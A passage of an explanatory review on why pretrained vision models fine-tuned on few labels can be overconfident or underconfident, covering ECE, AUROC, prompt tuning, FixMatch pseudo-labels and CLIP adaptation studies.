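# Overconfidence in pretrained vision models fine-tuned on few labels, and why their confidence misjudges learning difficulty

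## Confidence, calibration and learning difficulty: the basic ideas

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, say one of 200 bird species, and gives its choice a probability, called its confidence. People who build classifiers today usually start with a pretrained model, which someone has already trained on a very large image collection. They then fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on pictures from their own task. One to twenty-five labelled images per class can be enough for a usable result.

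Pretrained vision models fine-tuned on few labels are often accurate, but their confidence can be unreliable. Some researchers find it far too high and others far too low. Gan and Wei (2024), in *Erasing the Bias*, found that average confidence can even be higher with 25 labelled images per class than with 100, which makes the harder version of a task look easier. "Unreliable" can mean several things here, so understanding these findings requires some definitions.

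### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier with $K$ classes produces $K$ raw scores, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The $p_k$ lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The classifier predicts the class with the largest $p_k$, and its confidence $\hat p$ is that largest value. Confidence is therefore at least $1/K$, which is 0.01 on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

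If a model gives three classes logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model's confidence is the largest of these, 0.67. Adding 10 to every logit doesn't change these probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Doubling every logit raises the confidence to 0.87, and halving every logit lowers it to 0.51, but neither changes the predicted class. Two models can therefore make the same predictions, with the same accuracy, and differ widely in confidence. Temperature scaling, a common correction, adjusts confidence without changing predictions by dividing all logits by one number fitted on held-out labels.

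### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If it makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, about 80 of them should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

$$P(\hat y = y \mid \hat p = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $y$ the true one. No finite test set can check this directly, since confidence varies continuously and hardly any two images receive exactly the same value. The usual way round the problem is to sort predictions into $M$ bins of similar confidence, and then to compute the mean confidence and the accuracy within each bin.

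A reliability diagram plots these pairs, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, while overconfident bins fall below it and underconfident bins above it. The diagram doesn't show how many images each bin holds, so a large dip may come from only a few images.

Two single numbers summarise the same information. The confidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole test set: positive for overconfidence, negative for underconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) takes the absolute difference in each bin and averages over bins, weighting each by its share of the images:

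$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of images, $B_m$ is the set of images in bin $m$, and $\text{acc}$ and $\text{conf}$ are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin.

Suppose a model classifies 200 images. It gives 100 of them a confidence of 0.9 and gets 70 right. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60 right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.2 in the first bin and equals it in the second. Each bin holds half the images, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. Mean confidence is 0.75 and accuracy is 0.65, so the confidence gap is also +0.10.

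The confidence gap and the ECE are equal here only because no bin is underconfident. If 80 of the 100 images in the second group were right, accuracy would rise to 0.75 and the confidence gap would vanish, but the ECE would double to 0.20. Overconfidence in one bin and underconfidence in the other cancel in the gap but add up in the ECE. The ECE is always at least as large as the absolute gap, and the two are equal when no two bins err in opposite directions.

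*On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* (Singh, Bay and colleagues, 2021) derives the equality for a model that is overconfident in every bin, and checks how nearly networks meet that condition in practice. Accuracy was at or below confidence in 95 of 100 bins on CIFAR-100 and in 80 of 100 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. For networks like those, the ECE is close to the size of the overconfidence. Whether models fine-tuned on few labels are overconfident or underconfident is disputed, and the ECE can't settle the question because it has no sign.

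Using 15 bins, Guo and colleagues found that uncorrected networks typically had an ECE between 4% and 10%. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for LeNet, a small design from the 1990s.

Small differences in ECE are less trustworthy because binned estimates are biased and do not reliably converge on the true calibration error as the test set grows (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Early Stopping*). *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) surveys the alternatives and interprets them all in the same way. A model's probabilities describe a hypothetical world in which outcomes happen at exactly those rates, and a calibration measure captures how easily some family of tests could distinguish that world from the real one. ECE corresponds to one such family. The difference between an ECE of 3% and 4%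 means little if it comes from different bins or a small test set, but a confidence gap of twenty points would show up with any sensible choice of bins.

### Calibration is not separation

A model that is right on 65% of images and assigns a confidence of 0.65 to every prediction is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But its confidence can't help anyone choose which predictions to check by hand, because right and wrong predictions get the same score. The model lacks separation, which means giving right predictions higher confidence than wrong ones.

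Singh and colleagues call this property refinement and measure it with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The model with constant confidence scores 0.5, which is chance level, and a model that gives every right prediction higher confidence than every wrong one scores 1.

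The model in the 200-image example is moderately overconfident, with an unremarkable ECE of 0.10, but its confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones hardly better than chance. It makes 130 right predictions (70 at confidence 0.9, 60 at 0.6) and 70 wrong ones (30 at 0.9, 40 at 0.6), which gives 9,100 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. The right prediction has the higher confidence in 2,800 pairs, and 4,500 pairs are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is about 0.55.

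Singh and colleagues also constructed hypothetical cases, all with accuracy near 50%, to show that the two properties can diverge. One has an ECE of 0.06 and an AUROC of 77.4%, while another has a worse ECE of 0.18 but an AUROC of 99.46%. The second would be much better for discarding unreliable predictions, since a single confidence cut-off would remove nearly all the errors. The same divergence appears in real data. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a study of how people and AI systems can pool their judgements, plotted AI confidence separately for correct and incorrect answers and found that the two distributions overlapped heavily on some datasets.

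Berta and colleagues make the distinction more precise by splitting a classifier's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, into two parts. Calibration error is the part that the best possible remapping of the output probabilities would remove, and refinement error is the rest. Refinement here concerns telling the classes apart, which is closely related to sorting right answers from wrong ones. A correction that raises or lowers every confidence but keeps the images in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged. It can fix confidences that are generally too high or too low, but it cannot make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

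### Adapting a pretrained model with few labels

Most of the models discussed here are vision transformers. They cut an image into patches, turn each patch into a vector, and pass these vectors through a stack of layers, along with an extra vector used for classification. A final linear layer, the head, converts that extra vector into logits. Models of the same design differ in their pretraining. CLIP learned to match images with their captions, DINOv2 learned from images without captions or labels, and others learned from ImageNet-21k, a set of 14 million labelled images.

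The simplest way to adapt such a model is the linear probe, which freezes the pretrained model and trains only a new head, so the model's internal description of each image does not change. The probe takes little compute to train and is hard to get wrong, but it performs worse when the new task needs features the model did not learn in pretraining.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, about 86 million in the base-size vision transformer. It can change the features completely, which helps when data is plentiful but is risky with four images per class.

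Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) falls between the two, training a small set of parameters and leaving the rest frozen. *Visual Prompt Tuning* (Jia, Tang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the variant that Gan and Wei use. Visual prompt tuning (VPT) adds learnable vectors, called prompts, to the sequence of patch vectors. The shallow version adds them only at the first layer, and the deep version adds them at every layer. With fifty prompts per layer, the deep version adds 0.46 million parameters, about half a percent of the model's size.

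Adapters, another form of PEFT, are small two-layer networks inserted into each transformer layer, with a narrow middle that keeps the parameter count low. LoRA keeps the layers' structure and learns a correction to their existing weight matrices. For a $D \times D$ matrix, it trains two thin matrices, $D \times r$ and $r \times D$ with $r$ much smaller than $D$, and adds their product to the frozen weights. With $D = 768$ and $r = 4$, LoRA trains 6,144 parameters for that matrix, while full fine-tuning would train 589,824.

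In *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared these methods on 19 classification tasks with 1,000 training images each, carefully tuning the settings of every PEFT method.

| Method | Parameters trained besides the head | Mean accuracy in Mai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | none | 61.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.8 million | 70.0% |
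| VPT (deep) | 0.43 million | 75.6% |
| AdaptFormer (an adapter) | 0.46 million | 76.9% |
| LoRA | 0.55 million | 76.5% |

The PEFT methods score within about a point of one another and well above both extremes. Mai and colleagues take this as a sign that PEFT acts as a regulariser, keeping a large model from fitting a small training set too closely.

A thousand labelled images gives 200 per class on a task with five classes, but an average of between two and three per class on a task with 397. Studies of scarce labels therefore fix the number per class. Gan and Wei write N4 for four labelled images per class and N25 for twenty-five. Other researchers write 4-shot, or k-shot for k images per class. N4 means 40 labelled images on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 400 on CIFAR-100, which has 100.

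With this few labels, accuracy can depend heavily on the fine-tuning method. Gan and Wei fine-tuned CLIP on CIFAR-100 at N4, with unlabelled images as extra training material. VPT reached 77.10% accuracy, the linear probe 63.64%, and full fine-tuning 6.56%. The result for full fine-tuning reflects a collapse in training more than an inherent limit of the method, since it reached 70.80% when they trained a linear probe first. Any claim about a pretrained model's confidence with few labels is therefore specific to the training recipe.

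### Pseudo-labels and the confidence threshold

Labels are expensive, but unlabelled images are usually plentiful. Semi-supervised learning trains on both labelled and unlabelled images. Most current methods use pseudo-labels, which are the model's own predictions on unlabelled images, treated as true labels during training. Some of these predictions are wrong, so the methods need to filter them, usually by the model's confidence. Much of the interest in overconfidence comes from this use of confidence as a filter.

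The model case is FixMatch, which Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, proposed as a simplification of earlier methods. Each training step draws $B$ labelled images and $\mu B$ unlabelled ones. The labelled images contribute an ordinary supervised loss:

$$\ell_s = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} H\bigl(y_b,\; p(\alpha(x_b))\bigr)$$

Here $x_b$ is an image, $y_b$ its label, $p(\cdot)$ the model's output probabilities, and $H$ the cross-entropy, which for a labelled image is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class. The function $\alpha$ slightly alters the image with a random flip and a small shift.

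Each unlabelled image $u_b$ goes through the model twice. First the model classifies a weakly altered copy, giving probabilities $q_b$. If the largest of them reaches a threshold $\tau$, the corresponding class $\hat q_b$ becomes the pseudo-label. Then the model classifies a strongly altered copy $\mathcal{A}(u_b)$, with distorted colours or geometry and a patch cut out, and training pushes that second prediction towards the pseudo-label:

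$$\ell_u = \frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B} \mathbb{1}\bigl(\max q_b \ge \tau\bigr)\; H\bigl(\hat q_b,\; p(\mathcal{A}(u_b))\bigr)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so an image below the threshold contributes nothing. The total loss is $\ell_s + \lambda_u \ell_u$, where $\lambda_u$ weights the unlabelled part.

Sohn and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.95, $\lambda_u$ to 1, $B$ to 64 and $\mu$ to 7, so each step uses 448 unlabelled images. If 45 of these pass the threshold, their summed loss is still divided by 448, so the unlabelled term carries about a tenth of its full weight. Few images pass 0.95 early in training, and their number grows as the model becomes more confident. They suggest that this produces a "natural curriculum" without any added mechanism. FixMatch reached 88.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, using a network trained from scratch.

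The curriculum depends on a given confidence meaning roughly the same thing from one model to the next, and pretraining can change what it means. Gan and Wei got unsatisfactory results from competing methods with a threshold of 0.95, so they lowered it to 0.7. As Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, a high threshold leaves few pseudo-labels to learn from, while a low one lets in wrong labels that reinforce the model's mistakes. They also found clear differences in how spread out the output probabilities were across models with different pretraining and PEFT methods. A threshold of 0.95 can therefore be strict for one fine-tuned model and lax for another.

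Unlabelled images may not always be worth using. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with LoRA on six varied datasets and got an average accuracy of 55.7% from the labelled images alone and 53.7% from FixMatch. The best of the four existing semi-supervised methods they tried reached 59.7%. A model "fine-tuned on few labels" may therefore have trained only on the labelled images, or also on thousands of its own confident predictions, which partly shape its final confidence.

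### What "learning difficulty" refers to

Gan and Wei mainly argue that confidence fails to reflect learning difficulty, meaning how hard a task, class or image is for the model to get right with the labels it has.

Accuracy measures how difficult a whole task is at a given label budget. In Gan and Wei's experiments, FixMatch with VPT reached 77.10% on CIFAR-100 at N4, 84.05% at N25 and 86.17% at N100, so the same 100 classes are a harder task with fewer labels. Confidence tracks this kind of difficulty if mean confidence rises with accuracy from one budget to the next.

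Some classes within a task are harder to learn than others. Gan and Wei estimate this difficulty during training by counting the unlabelled images that the model assigns to each class with confidence of at least 0.7. They call this count the class's learning pace and treat a low count as a sign that the class is hard. The measure needs no extra labels, but it is partly circular because it relies on the model's own predictions. If the model confidently assigns a thousand images to the wrong class, that class looks easy. Accuracy on held-out labelled images of each class is a more direct measure, but with only four labels per class, there are rarely any to spare.

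A single image has no accuracy rate, since the model gets it either right or wrong. At this level, confidence reflects difficulty if it separates right predictions from wrong ones, meaning that right predictions get higher confidence. Gan and Wei also include out-of-distribution images, which come from classes absent from the labelled data. The model cannot classify these correctly, so its confidence on them should be low.

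The term cognitive deviation refers to the mismatch between a model's confidence and learning difficulty, both for tasks and for single images. A model's preference for some classes over others has a separate name, aggregated biases, because pseudo-labelling amplifies a preference that the pretrained model already had.

Gan and Wei argue that cognitive deviation is a different fault from poor calibration, and a hypothetical example supports them. The three accuracies above round to 77%, 84% and 86% at N4, N25 and N100. Suppose one model has mean confidences of 0.50, 0.58 and 0.62 at these budgets. It is underconfident by about 25 points at each budget, but it ranks their difficulty correctly. Suppose another model has mean confidences of 0.79, 0.87 and 0.85. Its confidence stays within three points of its accuracy, which most users would call excellent calibration, but it wrongly ranks N25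 as easier than N100.

That leaves two questions. When labels are few, is a fine-tuned model's confidence too high or too low? And even if it is too high or too low overall, does it still rank easier cases above harder ones? A model with well-calibrated confidence may still rank cases poorly, and one that ranks them well may still be poorly calibrated.

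## The case that few labels make fine-tuned models overconfident

Gan and Wei found that a pretrained model's confidence was already too high with four labelled images per class, and was higher with 25 than with 100. Confidence should instead rise with more labels, because they make the task easier and should make the model more accurate. Researchers who adapt CLIP with sixteen images per class have also found that its confidence exceeds its accuracy, mostly on kinds of images or classes that the labels did not cover.

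### Gan and Wei's comparison on CIFAR-100

Gan and Wei ran FixMatch on CIFAR-100 with 4, 25 and 100 labelled images per class, or 0.8%, 5% and 20% of the 50,000 training images. At each label count, they tuned CLIP's vision transformer with VPT and trained a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with many channels per layer, from random weights.

The Wide ResNet's average confidence rose from N4 to N25 to N100, as expected from the order of difficulty. The pretrained model was already overconfident at N4, and its average confidence was higher at N25 than at N100. Gan and Wei published the averages only as a graph, so this report gives only their order.

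The pretrained model was about two points more accurate at N100 than at N25, but less confident. So even without exact averages, the gap between confidence and accuracy was more than two points larger at N25, if accuracy on the plotted images differed by as much. If both models were overconfident, the one trained on fewer labels was more overconfident, as this side of the debate would predict.

But the order of the mean confidences alone can't show that either model was overconfident. Means of 0.62 at N25 and 0.60 at N100 would also be in the wrong order, yet both would be far below accuracy. At N4 the model's accuracy was about 0.77, so it was overconfident if its mean confidence was higher than that. A mean far above 0.77 is hard to reconcile with Gan and Wei's decision to lower the pseudo-label threshold from 0.95 to 0.7, because a very overconfident model would have put most images above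 0.95 anyway. Confidence may start lower and rise as the model trains on its own predictions, or the overconfidence at N4 may be moderate.

Besides pretraining, the two models differ in architecture, since one is a transformer and the other a convolutional network, and fine-tuning updates a small set of prompts in one and every weight in the other. The comparison therefore shows that average confidence tracks the label budget in one common training setup but not in another, without identifying which difference is responsible.

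### Right, wrong and unfamiliar images

The graph of averages covers whole tasks. Gan and Wei also compared the model's confidence on individual images it classified correctly, images it got wrong, and out-of-distribution images. The three confidence distributions overlapped heavily.

FixMatch's threshold is less effective because confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones poorly. If both had exactly the same distribution of confidence, a model with 77% accuracy would produce pseudo-labels that are 23% wrong at any threshold. Raising the threshold would discard images without making the remaining labels more accurate. The actual distributions overlap heavily but not completely, so the threshold helped, but less than its strictness suggests.

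Overlap can also occur when confidence is too low on average. It supports the case for overconfidence because the wrong and out-of-distribution images receive substantial confidence, which is too much for such images.

### Why "cognitive deviation"

The name is based on treating confidence as a model's estimate of difficulty, and the pretrained model's estimate was wrong both between label budgets and between individual images. Gan and Wei blame this for poor pseudo-labels and designed decoupled label smoothing to counter it.

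They distinguish cognitive deviation from miscalibration, but the two are more closely related than the separate names suggest. If the models at all three budgets were perfectly calibrated, each one's mean confidence would equal its accuracy, so ranking the budgets by confidence would give the right order. A wrong order therefore involves some miscalibration, though it can be small because the accuracies at N25 and N100 are only two points apart. The overlap in confidence between correctly and incorrectly classified images is more independent of miscalibration, because it can occur even with perfect calibration.

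### What pseudo-labels add

Every model in this experiment trained on its own predictions as well as on true labels, and that alone can raise confidence. When an unlabelled image passes the threshold with a confidence of 0.7, FixMatch sets a target of 1 for the predicted class. The model then learns to be more confident about that image, whether or not the prediction was right.

A Wide ResNet trained with FixMatch goes through the same loop, so the loop alone can't explain the difference. Xu (2023), in *Progressive Feature Adjustment for Semi Supervised Learning from Pretrained Models*, suggests why pretraining might make it worse. A pretrained model's features carry biases from the images it first learned from, which can make a classifier rely on patterns that only happen to accompany a class. The resulting wrong predictions become pseudo-labels and reinforce the bias. A network that starts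 from random weights also receives wrong pseudo-labels, but it has no inherited bias, so further training can adjust its features more easily. Xu found that training from a pretrained model was less likely to correct its early mistakes. This explains how errors persist, but it supports the overconfidence claim only indirectly, because repeated training on a wrong label increases the model's confidence in it.

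In *Language-Assisted Debiasing and Smoothing for Foundation Model-Based Semi-Supervised Learning*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2025) followed up on Gan and Wei's work. They found that a model trained with VPT and FixMatch on CIFAR-10 spread its pseudo-labels very unevenly over the ten classes. This reproduces the class preference that Gan and Wei call aggregated biases, but not the inversion between budgets.

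Zheng and colleagues also tracked how many unlabelled images passed the 0.7 confidence threshold on CIFAR-100 at N4, using DebiasPL, another pseudo-labelling method. At the tenth epoch, or pass through the training data, 76% did. They regard the remaining 24% as wasted. This pass rate guarantees only that mean confidence was at least 0.76 × 0.7, or about 0.53. The true mean was probably much higher, but the pass rate isn't enough to tell whether it exceeded the model's accuracy.

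If cognitive deviation were common, it would matter for Zheng and colleagues' own method, which uses the running average of confidence on unlabelled images to estimate how far the model has learned, and adjusts how strongly it corrects class preferences accordingly. That is reasonable if confidence rises with learning. Gan and Wei's result gives reason to doubt this but doesn't refute it, because they compared separately trained models, while Zheng and colleagues follow a single model through training.

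In *Rethinking Confidence and Thresholds in Pseudolabeling-based SSL*, Vishwakarma, Chen and colleagues (2025) link overconfident scores in pseudo-labelling generally to inaccurate pseudo-labels, lower test accuracy and longer training. They write that researchers have proposed many ways of choosing a threshold but have left overconfident scores "largely unaddressed". Some of what Gan and Wei saw may therefore come from FixMatch and not from fine-tuning on few labels.

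### CLIP before and after adaptation

Much of the work on CLIP avoids that problem because it uses no pseudo-labels. CLIP can also classify images before any tuning, which is called zero-shot use and provides a baseline. A text encoder turns a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", into a vector, and an image encoder does the same for the picture. The logit for a class is the similarity between the two vectors divided by a fixed temperature. That temperature is about 0.01 in the released models, so a difference of 0.02 in similarity becomes a difference of 2 in logits. Zero-shot CLIP is fairly well calibrated, so any damage from tuning is easy to see.

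Murugesan, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues measured that damage for several families of methods in *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (2024). CLIP-Adapter, TIP-Adapter and TaskRes are adapters that work on the frozen encoders' outputs rather than between a transformer's layers. CoOp, CoCoOp and ProGrad replace the hand-written words in the text prompt with learned vectors, and MaPLe also learns prompts for the image encoder. Murugesan and colleagues trained all of these on 16 ImageNet images per class and tested them on four shifted versions of ImageNet: freshly collected photographs (ImageNetV2), sketches, renditions such as paintings, and photographs chosen because earlier classifiers failed on them (ImageNet-A). The table gives averages over the four sets for CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder and CLIP with a vision transformer.

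| Method | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: ECE | Transformer: accuracy | Transformer: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 40.62% | 7.18% | 57.15% | 4.78% |
| CLIP-Adapter | 34.07% | 15.45% | 50.61% | 7.82% |
| TIP-Adapter | 41.45% | 19.04% | 25.86% | 63.63% |
| TaskRes | 41.18% | 11.25% | 58.01% | 7.52% |
| CoOp | 40.86% | 10.97% | 58.41% | 6.61% |
| CoCoOp | 43.36% | 7.69% | 59.74% | 4.83% |
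| ProGrad | 42.32% | 7.66% | not tested | not tested |
| MaPLe | not tested | not tested | 60.07% | 4.13% |

Every adapter made calibration worse on both versions of CLIP. The clearest example is TaskRes, whose accuracy stayed within a point of zero-shot CLIP while its ECE rose by about four points on the ResNet and nearly three on the transformer. Prompt learning harmed calibration less. CoOp raised ECE by about four points on the ResNet and two on the transformer, but CoCoOp and ProGrad barely changed it, and MaPLe lowered it slightly. Tuning on sixteen images per class therefore does not always cause overconfidence.

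The ECE has no sign, so it doesn't by itself show that the error is overconfidence, but Murugesan and colleagues describe the adapted models as often overconfident, even when wrong. For TIP-Adapter on the transformer, overconfidence follows from the accuracy and ECE in the table. Confidence can't fall below zero, so underconfidence can't contribute more to the ECE than the accuracy itself, here 25.86 points. The other 38 points or so must come from overconfidence. This result is extreme, with accuracy less than half of untuned CLIP's, and looks more like failed training than typical behaviour.

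Averages also hide large differences between test sets. On ImageNet-A, the ResNet version of CLIP has an ECE of 21.32% before any tuning, which accounts for about three quarters of its zero-shot average. On ImageNetV2, whose photographs most resemble the training images, CLIP-Adapter raised the ECE from 3.25% to 9.40%, but CoOp raised it only to 3.94%, and CoCoOp lowered it to 2.19%. Much of the harm from prompt learning therefore appears only on images that differ more from the training images.

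Murugesan and colleagues also tested adaptation without any labels. Test-time prompt tuning makes 64 altered versions of each test image and adjusts the prompt with one training step that makes the predictions more decisive by reducing their entropy. With the ResNet version, averaged over eleven ordinary classification datasets, accuracy rose from 56.03% to 58.03% and the ECE rose from 5.04% to 11.27%. The higher ECE is unsurprising because the objective rewards confidence without checking correctness. The effect varied by dataset, with the ECE falling from 5.64% to 3.78% on pet photographs and nearly tripling from 8.60% to 25.29% on textures.

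### The logit-range diagnosis

Murugesan and colleagues blame the loss function, and their argument is easy to follow with a small example. Cross-entropy on an image whose true class is $y$ can be written in terms of the differences between logits $l$:

$$-\log p_y = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-(l_y - l_j)}\Bigr)$$

Once the true class has the largest logit, the prediction is correct, but the loss is still above zero, and training can keep lowering it by scaling up the logits. For example, if the true class has a logit of 2 and the other two classes have logits of 1 and 0, the loss is 0.41. Doubling the logits lowers it to 0.14, and doubling them again lowers it to 0.02. The prediction stays the same, but confidence rises from 0.67 to 0.98. When the model already classifies its few training images correctly, nothing in the loss penalizes this. On shifted test images, the model makes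 more mistakes, and the larger logits make it confident in those too.

Earlier work on networks trained with full labels had described the problem as growth in the norm of the logits, the length of the vector they form. Murugesan and colleagues argue that this is the wrong quantity. Adding 10 to each logit in the example gives 12, 11 and 10, which raises the norm from 2.2 to 19.1 but doesn't change any probability. They propose using the range instead, the largest logit minus the smallest, and prove that multiplying the logits by any number above 1 increases both the range and the confidence. In adapted CLIP models with worse calibration than the zero-shot baseline, they found that the norm had gone down and the range had gone up.

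That is good evidence against the norm, but the range is only a rough guide to confidence. Logits of 4, 0 and 0 have the same range as logits of 4, 3.9 and 0, yet they give confidences of 0.96 and 0.52. Confidence depends more on the top class's lead over its closest rivals than on its lead over the weakest class. The theorem also assumes that training stretches all logits by the same factor, which may not happen in real adaptation. Still, the diagnosis has some practical support, because when Murugesan and colleagues scaled each image's logits back to their zero-shot range, the ECE of CLIP-Adapter on the ResNet fell from 15.45% to 8.95% with no change in its predictions.

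### Classes the labels left out

The most direct recent evidence of overconfidence comes from Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*. They split the classes of each of eleven datasets into two groups, tuned the transformer version of CLIP on 16 images from each class in one group, and tested it on the other. They could test it on new classes because CoOp's learned words are shared between classes, so putting a new class name after them gives a text vector for a class that had no training images.

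On these unseen classes, the average ECE was 4.43% for zero-shot CLIP and 12.45% for CoOp. Accuracy fell too, from 74.30% to 68.32%, so tuning made CLIP both worse at the new classes and less honest about it. The average covers a wide spread:

| Unseen classes from | Zero-shot accuracy | CoOp accuracy | Zero-shot ECE | CoOp ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 35.90% | 24.79% | 6.55% | 30.44% |
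| Textures | 60.60% | 52.98% | 6.86% | 20.82% |
| Human actions | 78.60% | 62.83% | 5.52% | 18.74% |
| ImageNet | 72.40% | 59.07% | 2.09% | 10.69% |
| Pet breeds | 97.10% | 96.49% | 3.42% | 1.67% |

Accuracy also dropped by several points or more on the datasets with the worst calibration. On pet breeds, where tuning barely reduced accuracy, calibration improved.

The ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but reliability diagrams show that confidence on unseen classes was higher than accuracy. Sharifdeen and colleagues trace this to the margin, the gap between the highest logit and the next highest, which tuning inflates on unseen classes. They also show that a larger margin doesn't fix this by itself, because when the top class is wrong, training for wide margins increases the wrong class's lead. This explanation is close to the logit-range diagnosis, but it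 focuses on the part of the range that most affects confidence.

Calibration also depends on the tuning method. CoOp, MaPLe and KgCoOp all trained on 16 images per class, but CoOp was much more overconfident than the other two. On unseen classes, MaPLe had an ECE of 5.76%, slightly above the zero-shot figure. KgCoOp, which keeps its learned prompts close to CLIP's hand-written ones, was below it at 3.71%. The label budget therefore can't by itself explain the difference, which more likely comes from how far tuning pulls the text vectors away from their pretrained positions.

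The CLIP studies show overconfidence with few labels on many datasets, without pseudo-labels. But the comparisons above all use sixteen images per class, so they can't show that fewer labels cause more overconfidence, or that confidence can rank label budgets in the wrong order. The evidence for those claims is still Gan and Wei's graph, which covers one dataset and one pseudo-labelling method. Their appendix has more plots of average confidence, with and without decoupled label smoothing, but they don't name the dataset, so the plots can't count as a replication on a second task.

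The CLIP evidence also comes largely from shifted images and unseen classes, where a tuned model has no labels to learn from. Someone who fine-tunes a model on a few labelled bird photographs usually wants to classify more photographs of the same species. When Sharifdeen and colleagues tested their tuned models on the labelled classes, the reliability diagrams showed underconfidence instead.

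## The case that they are underconfident instead

Models tuned on few labels can have confidence far below their accuracy on new images of the classes they trained on. The strongest evidence is in *Be Confident in What You Know* (Pandey, Pyakurel and Yu, 2024), where the tuned models classified most test images correctly but with very low confidence. Gan and Wei found the opposite on one of the same datasets.

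### High accuracy, low confidence

Pandey and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer that, unlike CLIP, was pretrained on labelled images. They used VPT for 50 epochs on 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 images per class from four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Food101 (101 kinds of dish) and Flowers102 (102 kinds of flower). They chose settings using two more labelled images per class and tested on each dataset's full test set. They used no unlabelled images in training, so pseudo-labels can't have affected the results.

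| Dataset | 1 image per class: accuracy | ECE | 5 images: accuracy | ECE | 20 images: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.6% | 0.437 | 88.7% | 0.255 | 92.7% | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.6% | 0.393 | 76.8% | 0.517 | 82.6% | 0.487 |
| Food101 | 35.7% | 0.263 | 65.6% | 0.424 | 74.9% | 0.460 |
| Flowers102 | 88.2% | 0.610 | 97.4% | 0.472 | 98.4% | 0.425 |

The smallest ECE in the table, 0.166, is about the same as the 0.1653 that Guo and colleagues measured for their badly calibrated 110-layer network. Most of the other ECEs in the table are more than twice as large.

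Accuracy this high implies that most of the calibration error is underconfidence. Confidence can't exceed 1, so overconfidence can't contribute more to the ECE than the model's error rate. On Flowers102 with 20 images per class, the model was wrong on 1.6% of images, so at least 0.409 of its ECE of 0.425 must be underconfidence. On CIFAR-100 with 20 images per class, at least 0.313 of the ECE of 0.487 must be underconfidence. With one image per class on CIFAR-100, the error rate is too high for this argument to work, but the reliability diagrams show accuracy above confidence in almost every bin. Pandey and colleagues also report that these models rarely made a prediction with confidence above 0.8.

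When nearly every bin is underconfident, mean confidence is close to accuracy minus ECE. On CIFAR-100, that gives mean confidences of about 0.09, 0.15, 0.25, 0.31 and 0.34 at 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 images per class. Between one and five images per class, accuracy rose by 28 points but mean confidence rose by only about 16, so the ECE rose too. On CIFAR-10, confidence rose faster than accuracy, so the ECE fell.

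These implied confidences rise with every increase in the label budget, as they do on the other three datasets. The models were badly underconfident, yet their mean confidence seems to have ranked the budgets correctly. They also distinguished images of the dataset they had trained on from images of another, with an AUROC of 79.5% at one image per class and 90.9% at five. Gan and Wei's model failed both at ranking and at telling datasets apart.

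Both teams used VPT on CIFAR-100 and reached almost the same accuracy. Pandey and colleagues got 76.8% with five labels per class, and Gan and Wei got 77.1% with four. Gan and Wei describe their model as overconfident, which would put its mean confidence above 0.77, while Pandey and colleagues' model had a mean confidence of about 0.25. The dataset, the accuracy and the scarcity of labels therefore can't explain the disagreement. But the teams used different pretrained models, and only Gan and Wei trained on pseudo-labels.

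### How far the result extends

Pandey and colleagues varied most parts of the setup, and the underconfidence remained. On CIFAR-100, with 1 to 10 images per class, the ECE was between 0.386 and 0.513 for adapters and between 0.296 and 0.384 for bias tuning, which trains only the constant terms added in a network's layers. Changing the number of prompts, or adding them only at the first layer, made no consistent difference. LoRA did somewhat better, with an ECE of 0.243 at one image per class against 0.393 for VPT, at nearly the same accuracy.

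Having many classes makes high confidence harder to reach, since softmax has to spread probability over all of them. But the models were underconfident with fewer classes too. On five-class tasks from CIFAR-100 with one image per class, accuracy was 63.6% and the ECE was 0.324. That implies a mean confidence of about 0.31, when the lowest possible value with five classes is 0.2. On five-class tasks from mini-ImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet, accuracy reached 89.5% and the ECE was still 0.418.

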